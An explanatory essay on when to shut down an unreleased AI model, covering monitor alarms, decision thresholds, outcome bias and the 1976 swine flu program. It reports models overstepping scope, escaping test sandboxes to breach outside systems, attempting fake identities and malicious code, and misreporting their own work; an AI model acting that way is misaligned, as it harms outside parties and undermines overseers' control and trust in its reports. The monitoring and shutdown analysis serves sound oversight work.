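# Emergency AI shutdown before release: deciding under a deadline and the risk of overreaction

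## What is decided, and why a model may need stopping before its release

An emergency AI shutdown stops every running copy of an AI model at once, outside the developer's normal release process, because someone fears serious harm. It may be needed before the public has seen the model, because developers run a new model for weeks or months in training, testing and internal use before they release it. This period is known as pre-deployment. A developer or government may have only hours or days to decide whether to shut a model down, usually with little evidence. It can respond to a false alarm by stopping a model that isn't dangerous, or it can let a dangerous model keep running, which is called a miss.

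In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a new model at nine on Thursday morning. The model is an agent, which means it carries out long tasks on a computer with little human help. At nine on Tuesday morning, 48 hours before the release, a monitor flags a handful of test runs. The monitor is a program that reads the records of the model's actions and raises an alert when something looks wrong. The test was a coding task with an instruction to stay inside one folder. The model followed that instruction in most runs, but in the flagged ones it opened files outside the folder, finished the task and did not mention in its report that it had opened them.

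The engineers see two possible explanations. The model may have read the instruction and deliberately disobeyed it. Or a configuration error may have dropped the instruction from those runs, in which case the model broke no rule it had seen. A careful rerun takes about a day. Meanwhile, one team is training the model further, another is testing it, and several hundred employees are using it with access to the company's code and the internet.

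Both explanations are plausible. Tests do go wrong. OpenAI (2026) revised the published health-question results of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, because the earlier evaluation was misconfigured. Sound tests can also rank the same models differently. After a security incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that protect the public product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Yet the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be right because the two tests put the models in different situations, but this makes a single clean or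 alarming result weaker evidence than decision-makers would like.

### How an unreleased model can do harm

Before its release, a model may already have most of what it needs to cause trouble: computers to run on, tools such as a web browser or a command line, and tasks that reward it for getting past obstacles.

An incident during an evaluation prompted OpenAI's new test. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* recounts that two models under test broke out of their isolated environment, gained internet access and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One model with a key role in the attack was unreleased, and OpenAI has never named it publicly. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned of the attack only a week after it happened. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, disclosed that its Claude models had also gained unauthorized access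 to outside organizations during testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions in its cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 model.

Training carries the same risk, because developers often train agents by letting them attempt tasks with working tools. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Internal use is a third route to harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describe each model's tests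 and risks, both have a section on the model's use inside the company.

An unreleased model can be more dangerous than a released one, because it may run without the safeguards that protect the version customers use. OpenAI says, based on later tests, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This is the company's assessment of its own product, made in hindsight, but if it is right, the attack was possible because the models were still in the laboratory.

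### From carrying on to deleting the weights

Several steps lie between ignoring the alert and destroying the model. The table lists the responses from mildest to most severe. The last one concerns the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

| Response | What it prevents | What it costs | How easily the developer can undo it |
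|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as planned | Nothing | Nothing at first; full exposure if the warning is right | Easily before the release, with difficulty after it |
| Delay the release | Harm that needs outside users | Revenue, reputation, perhaps a lead over rivals | Easily, by setting a new date |
| Restrict tools | Actions beyond the computers the model runs on | Slower work; some tests become impossible | Easily, by restoring access |
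| Suspend a training run | Further learning, and actions during training | Idle chips and staff, a later finish | Fairly easily, from the last saved state |
| Stop every copy | All further action by copies the developer controls | All work with the model, including tests that might clear it | Easily in technical terms; the lost time is gone |
| Delete the weights | Any restart from the deleted files, and their theft | The investment in training, and much of the evidence | Only by training again |

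Delaying a release, restricting tools and suspending a training run are all holds, which are temporary, reversible restrictions that allow time to investigate. OpenAI used a hold on GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, meaning roughly that it could find new security holes and work out attacks without a human guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. It released the model on 3 September, but at first only a group of testers could use its most advanced cyber capabilities.

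A more severe response does not always include the milder ones. Delaying the launch leaves every internal copy running, and suspending a training run does not stop the copies employees are using. For this reason, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat restrictions on training and on inference (running a finished model) as separate capacities. They argue that once a dangerous system exists, controls on training matter less and controls on running it matter more. So the engineers in the invented case need to know where the worrying copies are before they choose what to stop.

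Restricting tools is attractive because it takes little effort and directly targets what the model can reach. OpenAI later resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). But restrictions can fail, and the model in the September incident was already supposed to be offline.

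Stopping every copy removes that worry as long as the developer knows where all the copies are. Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours halting dangerous AI development, call a shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" while a system stays inside datacenters. If it has spread widely to personal computers, they consider it unclear whether a shutdown is feasible, and they list cutting parts of the electrical grid among the approaches for further research. So a shutdown is easiest early on, when the evidence is often weakest. It also limits the investigation, because engineers cannot watch how a model behaves while no copy is running. They can still study its records or restart a single copy in a sealed environment.

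Deleting the weights adds little to a shutdown. It guards against theft and a later decision to restart, but it does nothing about copies already outside the developer's control, and it destroys what investigators most need to examine. Barnett and colleagues do not include it among their emergency measures. Fortune reports that OpenAI "deactivated" the unnamed model from the Hugging Face attack, which may or may not mean that it deleted the weights.

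### Refusing a release: the case of GPT-6.1 Astra

An alarming test result can be ample reason to refuse to release a model and still be too weak to justify an emergency shutdown. A refusal is part of the normal release process, which determines whether the model is good enough for outsiders. Doubt counts against the model there, at least in principle, so it isn't released until someone shows that it meets the standard. When a shutdown is considered, the model is already running, and it keeps running until someone finds the evidence strong enough to stop it.

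On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra that it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope the user had authorized and for honesty about its own work. In tests the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, or used external tools when doing so could be unsafe. It also did not always report accurately what it had and had not done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model as having become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at respecting limits.

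Jain presented these as two sides of one trade-off. OpenAI wants a model to stay within scope, but it also wants to avoid "laziness", the habit of giving up when a task meets friction, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on earlier models in this respect. An agent often meets accidental obstacles, such as a broken link or a crashed program, which the user wants it to work around, but it also meets limits that somebody set on purpose. Training that rewards a model for getting past accidental obstacles can teach it to get past deliberate limits as well, while training that punishes every overstep can produce a model that stops at the first error message. The flagged runs in the invented case could come from this kind of persistence, which is one reason "deliberate disobedience" is hard to establish from a record of actions alone.

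None of the press accounts gives a failure rate for GPT-6.1 Astra, so an outsider cannot tell how far below the bar it fell. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression and, as Digital Trends reports, to keep refining the underlying model. GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market, and one day after the announcement OpenAI added a new line of always-on agents, powered by that model, to its system card. The pause in training its most capable models, which OpenAI had announced a few days earlier, was a separate decision about other incidents. By the definition at the start of this section, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was an ordinary, though unusually public, refusal and not an emergency shutdown.

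*OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, by Beaumont, described the refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra as a delay, while other outlets wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the model. Both descriptions turned out to be fair, because that version never reached the public but GPT-6.2 Astra did, on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (tests of whether a model does what people intend) but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Concern about honest reporting was one of the two grounds for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, so the additional work after the refusal did not remove the whole problem.

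*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) proposes risk thresholds to help companies refuse a release. These are measurable points, set beforehand, at which a specific dangerous scenario becomes possible. OpenAI's decisions of September 2026 only partly matched this approach. The company released GPT-6 Astra with extra safeguards, although the model met its critical threshold for cyber capability, and kept GPT-6.1 Astra internal because of how it behaved. Newman and colleagues would not call the first decision a breach of principle, since they define an intolerable risk as one without adequate mitigation. But people can still argue over what counts as adequate, and may well do so as a launch date approaches.

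### Who sets the deadline

A deadline is the time after which a choice is lost or gets made by default. Deadlines in this field range from the ninety minutes behind the withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to the weeks before a planned launch. The source of a deadline matters as well as its length, because the source determines whether anyone can move it.

Some deadlines come from the hazard. If a model is on its way to breaking into another company's systems, the time to stop it runs out when it succeeds. Nobody can postpone such a deadline just by deciding to, but a hold can sometimes push it back, since a model without internet access will need longer to do damage outside. The larger difficulty is that people rarely know when a hazard's deadline falls. In the September training incident, OpenAI had an alert within 15 minutes and could act the same day. In the Hugging Face attack, the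 deadline had passed a week before the company knew about it.

An outside authority, such as a regulator or a court, can also set a time limit. The developer cannot change this limit on its own, but it can challenge the order or ask for an extension, which the authority may grant.

The organization's own schedule is the easiest to move. Contracts, advertising and a conference may be tied to a launch date, but the organization can still change it. OpenAI gave up its October launch on the eve of its annual developer conference. When the replacement model appeared in November, the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg. Outsiders can't say what the missed launch cost, but the company could plainly afford it.

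In the invented case, the 48-hour deadline comes from the release schedule. The model will be released on Thursday at nine unless someone cancels, but one meeting can postpone the release and leave ample time for the day-long rerun. Postponing it would not stop the copies that several hundred employees are already using. If the model really is disobedient, the danger began before the monitor raised its alert, and the time to prevent harm may run out on Tuesday afternoon. The developer therefore has to decide both whether to release the model on Thursday and what to let the existing copies do until the rerun is finished.

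## What makes a shutdown an overreaction

Suppose the developer in the invented case stops every copy of its model on Tuesday morning. On Wednesday the engineers rerun the test on a single sealed copy and find that a configuration error had dropped the instruction, so the model never disobeyed anyone. The alarm was false, but whether the shutdown was an overreaction depends on what the developer knew on Tuesday.

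An overreaction is a response more drastic than was justified by the evidence, options and downsides known at the time. An underreaction is weaker or later than was justified. Both terms describe the quality of the decision, whether or not the warning behind it was right, so a shutdown can be justified even if it turns out to be unnecessary, and an overreaction can happen to prevent harm.

| | The model was dangerous | The model was harmless |
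|---|---|---|
| **The shutdown was justified** | A good decision that prevented harm | A good decision that proved unnecessary |
| **The shutdown was unjustified** | An overreaction that proved lucky | An overreaction with nothing to show for its cost |

On Tuesday the developer had a few flagged runs and two plausible explanations for them, and several hundred employees were using the model with internet access. If the engineers could have cut the model off from the internet and the company's code within minutes, stopping every copy was probably an overreaction, even if the model was disobedient. If they had no quick way to restrict it, the shutdown may have been justified even though the model was harmless.

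Most shutdowns can prove unnecessary even when every one was justified. If the possible harm is great enough, a 10% chance of danger justifies stopping a model. (The action threshold is the probability at which stopping becomes less harmful on average than not stopping.) In that case, a developer that receives ten warnings, each with a 10% chance of being right, and stops the model every time will on average stop nine harmless models and one dangerous one. Someone who looked only at the results would count nine mistakes, even though all ten decisions were sound.

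### Why reviewers judge decisions by their results

People who review a decision usually know how it turned out, and this affects their judgment even when it shouldn't. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, demonstrated this bias in five experiments. It differs from hindsight bias, which leads people who know the result to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. To separate the two, Baron and Hershey told participants the odds the decision-maker had faced.

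In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the risk was 8% in both versions. Across all the matched cases, the gap was 0.70 points. Many students remembered their rating of the earlier version and repeated it, which may have made the gap smaller.

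Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but as a group those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, yet all four had rated the successes higher.

An experiment with monetary gambles more closely resembles a shutdown review. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. When he took the $200, participants rated his decision 15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, but 9.3 if it would have won, though he received $200 either way. A developer that shuts down a model also accepts a known loss to avoid a gamble. If investigators later find that the model was harmless, the shutdown will tend to look like a worse decision than it was.

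The bias can even lead people to trust the worse decision-maker. In the last experiment, members of a class on decision-making read about a fellow student who drew a card from one of two decks and won $20 if it was red. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the other for a second draw. Switching makes sense after a losing card, because that card suggests the unknown deck has few red cards, but it doesn't make sense after a winning card. Yet when the student won both draws, 13 participants became more willing to let the student decide for them and one became less willing. When the student lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

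These were small groups of students, but the main result has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom read only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most participants thought outcomes should count. The 44 who thought otherwise still rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success. Nobody in either study was a professional investigator. Aiyer and colleagues mention evidence that seniority weakens the bias, so it may be smaller when experts review an AI shutdown.

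The result of a decision is sometimes fair evidence of how good the decision was. If reviewers cannot find out what the decision-makers knew, a bad result is a reasonable hint that they decided badly. Results from a series of similar decisions are also useful. For example, if a monitor has raised twenty alarms and all were false, the next one deserves less weight. But when reviewers do know what the decision-makers knew, they should not let the result sway them. If managers punish every shutdown that proves unnecessary, their staff will learn to wait for near-certainty, and if they praise a reckless launch because nothing went wrong, their staff will learn to repeat it. Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing a decision that turned out badly from the viewpoint of the person who made it, using only what that person knew. Decisions that turned out well rarely get an inquiry, but they need the same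 kind of review.

### Too much, too early, too long

A shutdown can go too far in its scope, timing or duration. A developer stops too much if it halts every copy when cutting off internet access would have controlled the danger. It stops too early if it could safely have run a quick check first and the result might have changed its decision. It stops for too long if it keeps the model off after new evidence has removed the reason for the shutdown.

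Each of these errors has an opposite. A developer stops too little if it postpones the launch but leaves a dangerous model running on hundreds of employees' computers. It can also stop too late. In OpenAI's September training incident, hours passed between the alert and the end of the run, but whether OpenAI stopped too late depends on what the staff knew during that time and how quickly they could have acted. A developer can also restart too soon, before anyone understands what went wrong. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that lifting restrictions before removing the threat brings back the original danger.

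A company can underreact and overreact to the same alert. If it ignores the alert for a day and then halts everything in a panic, it has acted too late and shut down more than it needed to. Existing rules give little guidance on when to end a shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty laws and other instruments for governing AI. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully explains when it may run again.

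### The swine flu vaccination program of 1976

Officials who decided on the American swine flu vaccination program of 1976 faced a choice similar to that of an emergency AI shutdown. They had a short deadline and little evidence for deciding how to respond to a possible catastrophe, which never came. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary the following year, commissioned a study of the program to learn from it. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), the resulting study, draws on official files and interviews with the people involved.

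In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey, fell ill, and one of them died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four cases, including the man who died. Scientists linked a similar virus to the pandemic of 1918, which had killed about 500,000 Americans, and few people under 50 were likely to have any immunity. Investigators searched for more cases, and by March they had found 13 sick men and signs of up to 500 infections, all at Fort Dix. They found no spread between people anywhere else in the world.

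The deadline came from the egg supply. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's batch. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) explains that the roosters were due for slaughter, after which production could not resume for several months. In a memo on 13 March, David Sencer, then the director of the CDC, described the situation as "go or no go", with about two weeks to decide.

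Most of the experts who advised him later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. They never compared these estimates at their meeting, and officials expressed less doubt as the warning moved up through the government. Sencer wrote in his memo of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Two days later David Mathews, then health secretary, told the budget director that projections showed the virus killing a million Americans that year.

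The egg supply set a deadline only for making the vaccine. Sencer's memo combined production with a plan to vaccinate 213 million people, so approving one meant approving both. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, later summed up the White House's reasoning: "So why decide twice?" Russell Alexander, an advisory committee member, asked when the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected a stockpile, because vaccination takes two weeks to produce immunity and air travel could spread the flu across the country faster than that. This was a serious argument, but officials did little to test it. Vice President Rockefeller suggested asking the military how to vaccinate the country within two to four weeks, and nobody followed up.

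President Ford announced the program in March. Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people before officials suspended them on 16 December. By then, doctors had reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an often paralyzing and sometimes fatal illness, in people who had been vaccinated. According to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, early data suggested that the syndrome was about seven times as common among vaccinated people. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases in 40 million people. It adds that later research on the link gave inconsistent results.

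The absence of a pandemic is a poor reason to call the program an overreaction, though many people remembered it as a fiasco. If the pandemic had arrived, the same decisions would probably have looked farsighted. Ordering the vaccine is easy to defend, given odds of a pandemic of up to one in five and a fixed production deadline. Planning for the whole population was also reasonable, since most people lacked immunity. The officials' clearest error was committing in March to vaccinations that could not begin for months, which Neustadt and Fineberg criticize as a "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided".

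Separating the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to use it would have saved little money, because the vaccine accounted for $100 million of the estimated $134 million cost. But a stockpile would have spared people the side effects unless an outbreak made the risk worth taking. The program also went on too long. Officials had set no condition for stopping it, and they began vaccinating in October even though the virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix.

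Sencer and Millar defend the program by arguing that, when lives are at stake, overreacting is better than underreacting. They are right that a large enough danger can justify an expensive precaution on weak evidence, but a precaution justified in this way is not an overreaction. Their maxim gives no reason to vaccinate people before it is necessary, and they accept that the decision to begin deserves "serious question and debate". Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who had pressed for immediate vaccination, offers a better kind of defense in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. He argues that his position rested on the best science available in an unprecedented situation. This is the right test, but it does not answer Alexander's question.

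### When stopping does damage

Suspending the swine flu vaccinations created another risk, because it also meant withholding the government's vaccine against A/Victoria, the ordinary flu of that period. That vaccine was available only in a mixture with the swine flu vaccine. In January 1977 A/Victoria broke out in a Miami nursing home. Califano, who tells this story in his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's study, weighed the risk of the vaccine against the risk of leaving elderly people unprotected and released the mixture.

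Stopping an AI system can also harm people and services that were not the target. Gruetzemacher sorts emergency measures by how much infrastructure they disrupt. The mildest affect a single datacenter at most. More severe measures shut down whole cloud regions or parts of the internet, and could break supply chains if they last for days. The most extreme cut off electricity and industrial production, which would probably harm billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. These are rough judgments, because the framework is a theoretical proposal for catastrophes that have not happened.

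Gruetzemacher proposes that the threat needed to justify a measure should be roughly proportional to the damage the measure would do. The same principle applies to smaller emergencies. Before stopping a system, decision-makers must account for collateral harm, which usually grows the longer the system stays off.

The risk of overreaction is not a reason to do nothing. Perez points out that even the stop button on an escalator can injure riders if someone presses it without cause. But when a man became trapped in an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026, people walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later.

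A shutdown usually does less collateral harm before a model's release than after it. An unreleased model normally runs in datacenters that the developer controls or rents, and its users are employees who until recently worked without it. If the developer in the invented case stops every copy on Tuesday, it mainly loses a few days of work. Six months after launch, customers might be using the same model to run a help desk or handle a hospital's paperwork, and a sudden stop would hurt people who had no part in the decision. A shutdown that is justified before release could therefore be an overreaction afterwards, even on the same evidence.

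Stopping an unreleased model can sometimes cause harm. A company's security team might rely on the model to watch for intruders, so stopping it would leave the company exposed. The model might also have copied itself to computers outside the developer's control, where stopping it would disrupt other people's systems.

### Can people be excused for not knowing?

One objection to judging decisions by what people knew at the time is that it seems to reward ignorance. A developer that never tests its models will have no alarming results, so it can always say that it had no reason to stop. An executive who shuts everything down without reading the records that would have explained the alert can likewise say that the shutdown was justified at the time.

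Reviewers can judge the decision whether to look for evidence by the same standard. They can ask what people already knew about the danger, how long a check would have taken, and whether its result could have changed what those people did. If the executive could have read the records in ten minutes while the model was cut off from the internet, shutting everything down without reading them was unjustified. If reading them would have taken a week and the model was already attacking another company, acting without them was reasonable. The swine flu officials fail this test in one respect, because they had months before vaccinations could begin and could have used that time to find out how fast the country could vaccinate people from a stockpile.

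OpenAI's delay in discovering the Hugging Face attack raises the same issue. The company could not respond to an attack it didn't know about, so its inaction during that week was not a separate failure of judgment. But before the attack began, OpenAI had chosen how closely to monitor its tests. Whether that choice was an underreaction depends on what the company then knew about its models' ability to break out, and on what better monitoring would have required.

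Reviewers have to guard against outcome bias here too. Baron and Hershey note that the argument for gathering more information is equally strong whether a decision turns out well or badly, but a bad result makes people notice that argument. If loose monitoring was a mistake for a developer that suffered an attack, it was also a mistake for one that monitored its models just as loosely and wasn't attacked.

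## How much evidence justifies a shutdown

Whether a shutdown is justified depends on how likely the danger seems and how much harm would result from stopping a safe model or failing to stop a dangerous one. In decision theory, the relative size of these two harms determines the action threshold, which is the probability of danger above which stopping the model is the better choice.

Doctors often have to decide on a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the classic threshold model for this decision, which they credit to Pauker and Kassirer. Treatment helps patients who have the disease and harms those who don't, so a doctor should treat once the disease is likely enough for the expected benefit to exceed the expected harm. The same reasoning works for deciding whether to shut down an AI model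 that may be dangerous, since the shutdown may also be unnecessary.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that on Tuesday morning the developer in the invented case must either stop every copy of the model or carry on. (A further test or a temporary hold might be better than both.) A shutdown costs 10 units, say millions of dollars, whether or not the model is dangerous, because the work stops either way. Carrying on costs 100 if the model is dangerous and nothing if it is safe.

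| | The model is dangerous | The model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Carry on** | 100 | 0 |
| **Shut down** | 10 | 10 |

Stopping a safe model costs 10 more than leaving it alone, so 10 is the cost of a false alarm. Leaving a dangerous model running costs 90 more than stopping it, so 90 is the extra cost of a miss. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, a shutdown saves 90 with probability p and wastes 10 with probability 1 − p. The two balance when

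90 × p = 10 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 10%. With other costs, the threshold p* is

p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + extra cost of a miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. It is 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad, and 50% if the two are equally bad. So an executive who won't stop a model until danger is "more likely than not" is treating a needless shutdown and a miss as equally bad, perhaps without realizing it. For this reason, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which applies the same formula to computer security alerts, replaces the usual fixed cutoff of 50%.

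"Dangerous" needs a careful definition too. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the classic formula fails when doctors define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent, because that outcome then affects both the probability and the size of the loss. A developer can make a similar mistake. Suppose a dangerous model is one that will break its limits when it gets the chance, and one in ten such models would go on to cause a loss of 1,000. The average loss is then 100, which already allows for the nine that do no harm. If the developer also lowers p because the model may never do any harm, it counts that possibility twice.

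### What an alarm is worth

The next step is to estimate how likely the model is to be dangerous, given the monitor's alarm. This depends partly on the base rate, the share of models at this stage that are dangerous. Suppose the base rate is 2%. The monitor flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. For both figures, a model counts as flagged if the monitor flags any of its runs during testing, so the handful of flagged runs on Tuesday counts as one alarm.

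Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to follow with whole numbers. The table applies it to 1,000 models at a base rate of 2% and to 10,000 models at a base rate of 0.2%.

| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 20 | 20 |
| Dangerous models the monitor flags | 16 | 16 |
| Safe models | 980 | 9,980 |
| Safe models the monitor flags | 49 | 499 |
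| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 16 in 65, or 24.6% | 16 in 515, or 3.1% |
| Average cost of carrying on after a flag | 24.6 | 3.1 |
| Cost of shutting down | 10 | 10 |

With a base rate of 2%, the alarm raises the probability of danger to 24.6%. The expected loss from carrying on is then 24.6, which is more than the loss from shutting down, so the developer should shut the model down even though about three flags in four are false. With a base rate of 0.2%, the same alarm from an equally accurate monitor raises the probability to only 3.1%, and carrying on has the lower expected loss. Shutting down becomes the better choice when the base rate is above about 0.7%.

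People tend to overlook the base rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many healthy people that false positives far outnumber true ones. The paper then describes a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intruders. If a detector catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% are real.

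When dangerous models are rare, reducing false alarms improves the reliability of a flag more than catching a larger share of the dangerous models does. In the invented case, catching every dangerous model would raise the probability that a flagged model is dangerous from 24.6% to 29%. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise it to almost 40%.

Long tasks make false alarms harder to avoid. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk as the chance that a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. If a monitor has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, it will wrongly flag about 5% of safe tasks that take 50 steps. An agent working for hours may take many more steps, which would raise that percentage.

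Engineers can also overestimate the danger by counting related alarms as independent evidence. One configuration error could have dropped the instruction from every flagged run, in which case a second flag adds almost nothing to the first. If the engineers still treated two flagged runs as independent, each as strong as the single alarm in the table, they would put the probability of danger too high, at 84%.

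A rule that accepts three false alarms for every real one may also be hard to follow. Axelsson believes that a security officer who gets frequent false alarms would quickly learn to ignore all alarms, although he offers no experimental evidence. If he is right, a monitor can fail because people ignore it, even when acting on its alarms would reduce losses. Over 1,000 models with a base rate of 2%, never stopping any of them would lead to a loss of 2,000, while stopping every flagged model would lead to a loss of 1,050, including the loss from the four dangerous models the monitor misses.

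### When acting on alarms costs more than it saves

A monitor can catch most failures and still be a poor guide to when to intervene. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) found this in *RESCUE* with simulated, AI-controlled robots that handle objects. One monitor raised an alarm when the robot's hand had barely moved for a while. The alarm ended the attempt and reset the robot to try again.

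The researchers calculated a break-even false-alarm rate, which is the share of successful attempts that the monitor can interrupt before its alarms cost more than they save. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and priced time so that a typical successful attempt cost 0.1. Failed attempts ran until a time limit of 220 steps. In the first of the two main tests, 13.7% of attempts failed, or about 0.159 failures for every success. The monitor caught 88% of these failures, at step 133 on average, so each catch saved 87 steps, worth about 0.09 resets. A false alarm cost about 1.24 resets, because it ended an attempt that would have succeeded and made the robot start over. The break-even rate was therefore

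0.159 × 0.88 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 1%

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms raised the average cost of a completed task by about 28% compared with ignoring them all. In the second test, which used a different AI model, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

Better detection would not have helped much. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would have been worth using only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2% to 3.3%. None of the monitors clearly beat doing nothing in the two main tests, although one saved money in another setting where 34% of attempts failed. Replacing the reset with a milder response, a short recovery movement, cut the extra cost to between a third and a thirteenth of what it had been, but intervening was still not clearly better than never intervening.

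The same calculation gives a very different answer for the invented AI developer. With a base rate of 2%, its monitor could wrongly flag up to 14.7% of safe models before acting on every alarm became worse than ignoring them all. It actually flags 5%. The answers differ mainly because a miss does more harm in the developer's case. A robot whose failure goes unnoticed wastes a little time, so an alarm has to be right about 93% of the time to be worth a reset. In the first test, only about two-thirds of alarms were right. For the developer, a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so only one alarm in ten has to be right.

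Like a model shutdown, a robot reset may interrupt something that was going well. But a new attempt starts immediately after a reset, while after a shutdown everyone has to wait until the developer allows a restart. All 262 failures in the study were timeouts in a simulator, so they caused no damage or injuries. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also chose the costs rather than measuring them. Their break-even rates of 1% and 0.45% are therefore no guide to how many false alarms an AI developer should accept.

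The difference between the intended and actual false-alarm rates is more relevant to AI developers. The monitors were set to wrongly flag 5% of successful attempts in one set of data, but on new data the rate rose to about 7% for the monitor described above and 26.5% for another. A developer could easily have the same trouble, since each new model behaves differently from the ones used to set up the monitor. If the true rate in the invented case were 7%, a flag would mean a 19% chance of danger, and the shutdown would still be worthwhile. At 26.5%, the chance would be less than 6%, and the shutdown would not be worthwhile.

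### If nobody knows the probabilities

The 2% base rate is a guess, because no developer has a record of how many out of 1,000 similar models turned out to be dangerous. Axelsson concedes that the probabilities in his calculation are subjective. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), which discusses how to treat AI systems that might be able to suffer, points out that a threshold cannot guide anyone who cannot say with confidence which side of it a probability falls on.

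But the developer doesn't need an exact figure to know whether the probability of danger is above the 10% threshold. If the engineers' estimates of the base rate range from 1% to 5%, the alarm raises that probability to somewhere between 14% and 46%. That whole range is above the threshold, so the engineers can disagree about the base rate and still agree to shut the model down. They have to compare their estimates to find out whether they agree, which the swine flu experts never did at their 1976 meeting.

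The objection has more force when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. If the base rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2%, the probability after the alarm ranges from 3.1% to 24.6%. The developer can still compare the losses from choosing wrongly. On average, shutting down would lose 6.9 more than carrying on if the true probability is 3.1%, but 14.6 less if it is 24.6%. This favours a shutdown, but only weakly, because the comparison ignores which figure is more likely. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* takes a similarly cautious approach, escalating a highly uncertain alert even when its score is slightly below the threshold. That rule is easier to justify because escalation there means a closer look by a security team, which is much less disruptive than a shutdown.

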